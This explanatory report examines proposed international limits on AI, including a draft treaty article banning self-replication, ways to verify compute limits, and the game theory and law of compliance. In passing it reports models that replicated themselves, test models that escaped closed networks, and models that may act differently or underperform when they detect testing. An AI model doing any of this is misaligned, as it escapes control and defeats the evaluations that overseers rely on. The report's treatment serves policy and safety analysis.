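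Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signalled even less commitment when they issued a joint "peace declaration" in Shenzhen. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought, but Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). His remark suggests that at least one of the three did not intend to create legal duties, though it is not conclusive, because a promise can be binding even if nobody can enforce it.

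An American president could easily make a binding version by announcing to all states that the United States "will not allow an AI system to decide to launch a nuclear weapon". If the United States later allowed this, it would commit an internationally wrongful act. But the promise would not bind China or Russia, and it would cover only its stated terms. In 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case against France because France was about to test underground. The ICJ refused because its earlier judgment concerned tests in the atmosphere. Similarly, a promise about the decision to launch would leave a government free to let AI recommend a launch to a president with five minutes to respond.

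### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four measures: controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to see that the company fixes problems.

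One of the accord's controls is close to a red line on behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

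The accord is not a treaty, because only one government took part and companies cannot conclude treaties. It might still matter in a dispute between states. If an American company's agents broke into a foreign ministry, the United States could cite the accord as evidence that it had taken care to prevent this. The other state could reply that the US government already knew about several breaches and chose measures it had no power to enforce. The reply looks stronger, unless the audits turn out to be rigorous.

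### A treaty article on self-replication

The ban on self-replication is useful to try drafting because it appears in the Beijing statement, the Global Call and the Pro-Human Declaration. A first attempt might read as follows.

> 1. **Definition.** An AI system replicates itself if it causes a working copy of its model weights, or a new model of similar or greater ability, to run on another computer.
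> 2. **Duty.** Each Party shall require developers and operators in its jurisdiction to prevent replication that the operator has not authorised. A person must give the authorisation in advance and specify where the copies may run, how many there may be and for how long.
> 3. **Test.** Before release, an independent evaluator shall give the system 1,000 tasks on a closed network. In each task, replication would be useful but nobody has authorised it.
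> 4. **Threshold.** The developer shall not release the system if it replicates itself even once in the test.
> 5. **Research.** Paragraphs 2 and 4 do not apply to experiments on a closed network if the researchers have notified their government and can shut down every copy.

This draft forbids a behaviour, whereas the Beijing statement forbids an ability. This matters because copying files and starting programs are ordinary computer skills. AIwire's *AI Scientists From China Warn AI Has Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2025) reports that Fudan University researchers found two models, from Meta and Alibaba, that could already replicate themselves without human help. A ban on the ability might therefore outlaw most capable agents, including those that never use it.

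#### Where the draft fails

The definition is both too wide and too narrow. Business Standard notes that AI systems already help companies develop their next models. If a system writes most of the code for its successor and a manager approves the budget, it is unclear whether the system or the company created the new model. The definition is too narrow because an agent could continue its work elsewhere without copying any weights, by passing its instructions and notes to another company's model that was already running.

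The draft's authorisation requirement can become a formality. A company that uses an agent to manage its servers might reasonably allow it to start up to 500 copies in two data centres when demand rises, but the draft would also let the company authorise a million copies anywhere in the world for ten years. A criminal who downloaded a published model could authorise it to spread through other people's computers. The drafters could fix this second problem by also requiring permission from each computer's owner, but the criminal would probably ignore that rule.

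**The test** cannot detect rare failures. Suppose a system replicates itself without permission in one out of every 1,000 such tasks. Its chance of passing is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. If customers then gave it a million similar tasks, it would make about 1,000 unauthorised copies. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million, evaluators would need about three million tasks without a failure. Even that assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Claude Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation, and another model might recognise a simulation and behave better in it.

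**The research exception** covers the kind of test in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of the network. It should apply only if the network is actually closed, so that a company loses its protection when a system gets out. If the exception depended on whether researchers believed the network was closed, it would excuse OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents.

The article deliberately requires only due diligence from each state. If it instead required states to "ensure" that no system ever replicated itself without permission, one escaped copy could put a state in breach. That stricter duty would protect victims better, but fewer governments would agree to it.

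The draft would still settle some cases. If an agent copied itself onto a hospital's server without authorisation, the operator would have failed in its duty, whatever the agent intended. A state with no rules against this would be in breach even before the agent copied itself.

### Objections to red lines

Critics can fairly call most of the existing texts vague. Terms such as "unduly", "substantially" and "major military actions" allow two governments to support the same red line while permitting different things. Supporters of the Global Call answer that experts should work out the definitions, and they point to a March 2026 report in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways people could misuse AI. Vague terms are also common in law, and courts gradually make them more precise. That works in the EU, where judges can interpret Article 5, but it would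 work less well for a treaty without a court, because each state could interpret the terms for itself.

A precise red line can quickly go out of date. A limit on training compute, for example, would gradually weaken as algorithms improved. One solution is to put the prohibition in the treaty and the numbers in an annex that is easier to change. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, the parties can vote by special majority to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every party without another round of ratification. The same method could keep an AI test current, but it would not help if the treaty prohibited the wrong thing. Bans on uses carry the least risk of this. A rule that a person must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons does not depend on how the software works.

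Red lines could also hold back useful work. A model that understands viruses well enough to help a terrorist may also help a vaccine laboratory, and a ban on AI improving itself could slow medical research. The Tribune adds that India has long argued against rules that would freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. Supporters reply that they want to forbid only a few things and leave other innovation alone. This is convincing for nuclear launches, where a ban would not hinder civilian research. For bans on capabilities, drafters could limit the harm to research by letting approved laboratories use models that the public cannot. A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice the most benefits if its supporters are wrong about the danger, so it needs the strongest evidence.

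cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to the whole approach because he thinks a worldwide agreement would take years, while companies carried on as before. He wants governments to enforce European AI law and existing hacking laws now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could do this while they negotiate, and it would probably produce results sooner. But hacking laws that require intent may not cover accidents like the Hugging Face breach, so some countries would have to change them first.

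## How compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. A government that accepted a ban on self-replicating AI, for example, would want to know whether its rivals were obeying it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that states may refuse an otherwise attractive deal if they cannot verify it, because each fears being the only one to comply.

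Software is difficult to inspect because, unlike a missile, it can be in many places at once. A company can copy a model's weights in minutes, keep the copy on a hidden disk, and alter the model once the inspectors have left. Inspectors who found nothing would know only that no forbidden model was on the machines they examined. Inspection also exposes secrets, since anyone with enough access to check how a company trained a model may have enough access to steal the model.

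Most proposals rely on monitoring hardware, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and need large buildings, cooling and electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, explains that chips are easier to account for than the other ingredients of AI because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

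Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors must establish that a state described its use of chips truthfully, that this use complied with the rules, that its known data centres were used for nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so perfect monitoring of declared sites is of little use if nobody searches for undeclared ones.

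### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and has drafted a full treaty to prevent this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, relies on training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

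The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and hand over the training code. The limit is lower, at 10²³, for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can withdraw those whose weights are public. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few hobbyists.

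The time a training run takes is

T = C ÷ (N × p × u)

where C is the compute, N the number of chips, p the operations each chip can perform per second, and u the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 of them would reach the ban after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. MIRI itself arrives at two years, because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.

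Two of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, set a much higher threshold and would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long training would take on clusters of different sizes, and whether Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites would notice the building if its owner didn't try to hide it.

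| H100 chips | 10²² FLOP (MIRI: report) | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI: ban) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti, Aguirre: ban) | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years | No |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 800 years | No |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years | Unlikely |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 10 months | Yes |

To enforce a ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would mainly have to find sites with about 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. To enforce MIRI's ban, they would have to find a site with 1,000 chips within a month. MIRI chose a lower threshold to leave a margin of safety, but this makes verification much harder. MIRI's limit on further training of existing models is the easiest to break. Sixteen undeclared chips could exceed 10²³ FLOP in about six months, which is enough training to change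 a published model substantially.

### Finding the chips

**Registers and sales records.** MIRI's draft gives each state 120 days to list its clusters, with the location, type and serial numbers of the chips. States would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could compare these lists with manufacturers' sales records.

New chips would be the easiest to track because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Existing chips would be harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work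 to trace much of the rest but leave about a million chips without a known owner. Even known owners may not disclose which buildings their chips are in.

Smugglers can also evade a register. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling that already undermines American export controls. One remedy is to make owners prove where their chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers video inspections of data centres relatively established, but audits of the computing power that cloud companies rent to each customer would be new.

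Satellite images can reveal a large AI data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and removing the resulting heat takes equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

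Electricity records can reveal the heavy, constant load of a data center. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and a government could put its chips inside one of them or underground. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Satellites are available now and need no permission from the state they observe, but they mostly identify sites for inspectors to visit.

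### Checking what the chips do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates **on-site inspection** as deployable today but labour-intensive. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, look for hidden rooms and install cameras. But they cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

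MIRI's draft treaty provides for continuous monitoring of declared sites, and if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. For suspected secret sites, it copies the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A majority of the new agency's executive council could order an inspection, up to 20 times a year in any one country, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. The state could wipe the disks in that time, but it probably could not remove thousands of chips, because officials could watch the site and search vehicles as they left.

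Mechanisms built into chips could provide more information with fewer people on site. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of every job. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined used this method to run code on each other's private data.

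Companies designed these features to protect commercial data, and Harack doubts that they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities revealed in 2024 in the security technologies of Intel and AMD alone. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Trust is another obstacle because an American chip that reports on its owner looks like a spying device to Beijing. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) links Chinese suspicion to a 2025 proposal by American lawmakers to track AI chips and disable them remotely.

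Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides could design them together and take samples apart. A network tap would record data passing between chips, and a power meter would show how hard the chips were working. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because precise monitoring might take one device per chip, and nobody has fully worked out how to interpret the recordings.

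**Partial recomputation** checks whether a company described a training run truthfully. It would work roughly as follows.

1. During training, the company saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. It gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if the company changed the file.
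2. After the run, inspectors pick some of the intervals at random.
3. The company brings the files for those intervals to a neutral data centre that both sides guard, where computers check the fingerprints and repeat that part of the training.
4. If the result is close enough to the next saved version, the interval passes. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Suppose the company had faked 5 per cent of the intervals. Repeating 60 of them would expose at least one fake with a probability of

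1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent. This assumes that a fake always fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might construct false records that pass, and researchers are still looking for ways to detect them. The neutral data centre does not exist yet either.

Recomputation also cannot detect work the company never declared. Inspectors could look for undeclared work by comparing the declared work with the power the chips used, but a small error could hide a significant amount. In 30 days, 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors' estimate of the work done was 5 per cent too low, the owner could hide 5 × 10²³ operations a month and exceed the limit in MIRI's ban in two months. The same error would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁷. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything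 that enters or leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors better evidence about known sites but would not help them find secret ones.

### Tests of models and reports from people

Some red lines concern what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Inspectors could test declared models for these capabilities in the neutral data centre, without removing the weights. The test questions may have to stay secret too. Harack points out that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass. AI companies and government institutes already run capability tests, but a model may score below its actual ability, either because its developer trained it to or because it detects that it is being tested. Testing products on sale would also miss any model a government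 kept for itself.

People who worked on a secret project could reveal it without any new technology. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be about 18 per cent. But a government could choose a small, loyal team, watch its members closely and threaten their families, so their decisions would be far from independent. AI may also shrink the team by doing more of the engineering.

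MIRI's draft tries to encourage whistleblowing by cancelling confidentiality agreements that forbid reporting violations and by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview staff, and intelligence agencies could recruit informants or intercept messages. These methods are available now, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a state determined to evade them.

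### Ways around a compute limit

A treaty could fail to limit what AI can do even if inspectors counted every chip correctly, because compute is only a rough measure of capability.

If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years 1.25 × 10²³ operations would achieve what once took 10²⁴, and 16 hidden chips could do this in about seven months instead of five years. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agency's technical staff could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. However, inspectors would have to find smaller sites to enforce lower limits.

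MIRI would also ban research that makes training more efficient. This ban would be harder to verify than the compute limits, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that work. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire them.

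Distillation trains a new model on the output of an existing one, so part of the compute behind the new model was used in an earlier training run. A developer could download DeepSeek-V3, have it write millions of worked solutions, and train a new model on them with 9 × 10²¹ operations, just below MIRI's reporting threshold. The new model might be much more capable than one would expect from that figure. A treaty could require developers to count the compute behind their training data, but inspectors would then have to trace where the text came from.

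Developers could also split a training run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in 18 days if the connections between them didn't slow the training. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be a violation, but no single building would attract attention. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training over long distances will become almost as efficient as training in one place. If it does, inspectors will have to depend more on tracing chips from the factory and on informants than on satellites.

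A limit on training also does not cover the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if many copies work in parallel, so its abilities can grow without new training. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so a treaty that required slow connections could prevent training while allowing the model to keep serving customers. To find out whether the model was doing something dangerous, however, inspectors would need to know what people were asking it to do.

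MIRI accepts that this is much harder to verify than a training run. In August 2025, it was somewhat reassured by the view that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research. That view is less reassuring now that AI systems help companies develop their next models.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It keeps accounts of declared material, inspects sites, takes samples from surfaces and studies satellite images. MIRI notes that the agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A chip register would resemble the IAEA's accounts, and cameras in data centres would do much the same job as those in nuclear plants.

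The comparison with nuclear inspections works less well for what the facilities produce. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors may find long afterwards, but a training run produces a file and need not leave any physical trace. Inspectors who discover a secret stock of uranium can remove it. Unlike uranium, a model can be copied, so they could never be sure of having found every copy.

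Inspectors of AI data centres would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month. A cluster of 10,000 chips would exceed the limit in MIRI's proposed ban in three days, so monthly visits would usually come too late. Continuous monitoring is therefore more important for data centres than for most nuclear sites.

Nuclear history also suggests that states may accept less inspection than a treaty needs. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required inspections on the ground. The United States wanted seven a year, but the Soviet Union feared espionage and offered three. They settled on a treaty that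 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hardest to verify.

An AI treaty might begin with the largest data centres. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data centres today but could do so after five years of serious effort. In the MIRI study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. The two views are compatible. A state could already prove much about its compliance if it let foreign inspectors live in its data centres and switched off whatever they could not check. Harack and colleagues are looking for methods that would also be acceptable to a state unwilling to expose its secrets.

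### Why a weapon's autonomy is harder to verify

Rules on autonomous weapons would be much harder to check. Harack and colleagues describe the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and say it would still be only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to check than limits on large training runs, partly because the hardware is smaller. A large training run occupies thousands of chips in a building with its own power supply, but the software that lets a drone choose a target can run on a small computer inside the drone. An army may have thousands of drones, and they move. Chip registers, satellites and power meters are therefore almost useless for checking whether drones carry such software.

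Even with the drone in hand, inspectors would struggle to tell whether it can attack without an officer's approval, because that may depend on one setting. Inspectors could see its camera, computer and explosives, but the army could show them a version of the software without the autonomous mode and install another after they left. Because the Geneva definition depends on capability, inspectors would have to examine the targeting software itself. No army will readily allow that, because an enemy who knows how a weapon recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

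Checking how a weapon is used is no easier than checking how it is designed, because a strike looks the same whether a pilot or the software chose the target. If a drone keeps finding moving targets after jamming has cut its radio link, it is probably autonomous, but that evidence appears only in battle, where inspectors cannot go.

Armies could keep better records by having each drone store a fingerprint of its software and a digitally signed approval for every strike in a sealed unit that investigators could open after an incident. If the army handed over the unit and had not tampered with it, the records could show that the general's weapon attacked the school without anyone's approval. They would not show whether an approval involved any judgement. An officer who studied the target for ten minutes would leave the same signature as one who pressed the button after 20 seconds. The recorded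 times might differ, but an officer who took longer did not necessarily take more care.

States could instead limit something inspectors can see, such as the number of armed drones of a certain type, much as Cold War treaties limited missiles. Such a limit would be easier to verify, but it would also restrict drones whose pilots choose every target.

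## Why states would or would not accept and enforce limits

Even if inspectors could check every data centre, governments would have to want a treaty, let the inspectors in and respond when a state cheated. Whether a government wants a treaty depends largely on what it expects to gain by racing ahead alone.

### When holding back makes sense

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either holds back or puts speed ahead of safety, which the paper calls racing. If either country races, the model lowers both countries' payoffs to represent dangers such as losing control of the AI.

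Suppose arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second 2. If both countries race or neither does, each has a 50 per cent chance of arriving first, so each can expect 6. If only one races, it has a 75 per cent chance of arriving first, so it can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and its rival can expect 4. The table subtracts the shared cost from these figures if at least one country races.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 4 |
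|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 2 each |

With a shared loss of 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each ends up with 5 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would not change the incentive to race. A treaty would have to penalize cheating enough to outweigh the gain. Racing alone gains a country 1, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 2.

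With a shared cost of 4, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. Restraint is stable once both sides expect it, but so is the race. In this model, a country should hold back if

*p* ≥ *g* ÷ *c*

where *p* is the probability that its rival will hold back, *g* is the advantage of racing before the shared cost (here 2), and *c* is the shared cost. If *c* is 4, the country has to be at least 50 per cent confident in its rival. If *c* is 20, 10 per cent is enough.

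Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous for all sides that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They are responding to people who want to win the race because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, the winner might lose control of a system more powerful than any army, and whoever controls it at home could overthrow democracy.

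Fear of losing control of AI does not by itself stop a race to build it. A government might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the system.

In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In their model, this holds if the shared losses exceed the advantage of racing and each side has reason to rely on the other's restraint. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes basing that reliance on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust.

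Others doubt that the two countries' interests are similar enough. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade. A change to the numbers shows how being behind could give China a reason to break a treaty. With a shared cost of 3, two equal countries would have no reason to break it. But if the treaty left China a 10 per cent chance of arriving first and racing would raise that to 50 per cent, racing would gain China 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, which is more than the shared cost. Consistent with this, an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is.

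*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) is more pessimistic about arms control in general, arguing that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. This is a serious objection to limits that protect the existing balance of power, but a weaker one to limits on uncontrollable AI, since losing control of AI would not serve China's aims either.

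Timing could also undermine restraint. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that verification deters cheating less as AGI appears imminent, because little time remains to punish a violation. It recommends agreeing in advance on measures that make a state's position after AGI depend on its conduct beforehand. It adds that a state cannot prove its compliance if it cannot see what its own AI industry is doing, so domestic registers and audits have to come first.

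### Inspections that expose the host

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely limit their weapons mainly because inspections would also reveal their military weaknesses. Someone who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the rarity of these deals, because a state could let inspectors look everywhere. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to exploit what it learns.

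Suppose a rival insists on a 70 per cent chance of detecting a secret project, but any inspections that give it more than a 50 per cent chance would leave the host dangerously exposed. Then no deal is possible, even if both states would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the host was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat.

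Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office that guarded him. He had reason to obstruct them, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

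The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The final deal relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

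Inspectors in an AI data centre might learn where its power supply is vulnerable, how to steal the models and which military tasks it performs. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Katzke and Futerman think this separation would make the risk from inspections manageable for superintelligence. They draw on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which argues that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is not yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

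A huge training cluster is easy to see, but companies use the same kind of cluster to build ordinary products, and some of those products already help armies choose targets. Methods that show inspectors only whether a company complied, such as partial recomputation, would serve the same purpose as the sensor used under the INF Treaty. Companies may still resist inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

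States can avoid the trade-off if they can check compliance from outside. After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because shipyards took years to build them in full view. They failed to limit military aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. The largest data centres are as conspicuous as battleships but much quicker to build. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the fastest a frontier facility can be built is about four months.

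### A ban that held and one that failed

In 1995, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It provides for no inspections, yet the United States, Russia and China have all joined, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely. Armies gave up little, because they kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs and had other ways to disable a soldier. States also acted before the weapons were part of anyone's war plans.

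The INF Treaty required more of its parties and achieved more. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, but the United States later accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts the INF Treaty among several abandoned agreements that had made relations between East and West more predictable.

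A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons resembles the ban on blinding lasers, since governments would give up little by accepting it. A limit on training resembles the INF Treaty, because it would restrict something valuable and a country outside it could catch up, but it would also hold back civilian products, which the INF Treaty did not. Autonomous weapons are closer to landmines, which five European states decided they needed again once they feared a Russian invasion. One advantage of limits on AI over these older bans is that a government that secretly trained an uncontrollable AI would endanger itself as well as other countries, while secretly keeping missiles mainly endangered others.

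### What other parties may do about a breach

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states respond to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, the injured party may suspend or end it. If it has more, any other party may suspend its own obligations when the breach radically changes every party's position, and disarmament treaties are the usual example. A secret training run far above the limit would probably qualify, but a late report would not. However, a country that suspends a limit on training joins the race. The threat of suspension may deter a breach, but carrying it out leaves both countries racing, the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

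An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must end when the wrongdoer complies. The injured state must first demand compliance, and it may not use force or violate fundamental human rights. It could suspend a promise to supply chips, or perhaps briefly disable the forbidden project through a cyber operation, but destroying the only copy of the project's model weights would be hard to justify. Each state judges for itself whether there has been a breach, but if it is wrong, its countermeasure is unlawful. A state that never promised to sell chips can stop selling them without this justification.

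The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. The Council could therefore enforce an American-Chinese agreement against a third country, much as it once imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, but not against the United States or China.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a version of MIRI's draft treaty, would create a separate council whose first members are the United States and China. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. This process is much faster than usual diplomacy, but the council would still find it hardest to act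 against its own leading members.

### Leaving the treaty

A government that wants to race may be able to withdraw from the treaty instead of breaking it. Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea invoked one in 2003 to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and states still disagree about whether it succeeded.

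A treaty is harder to leave if it has no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks these conditions might be met if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

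Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when states could safely relax the limits. A party could withdraw with four months' notice, the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. That would give members time to respond to a state that had to build one, but much less protection from a departing member with 10,000 chips already installed, which could exceed MIRI's limit in three days. A better clause would keep inspectors in place throughout the notice period and make that period longer for states with large clusters. Withdrawal would not cancel a state's responsibility for earlier breaches.

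### Could a state bomb a data centre?

Scher and colleagues would go further than sanctions. Their draft lets a state take "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence. These are a last resort and include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. They base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they say may require pre-emptive action.

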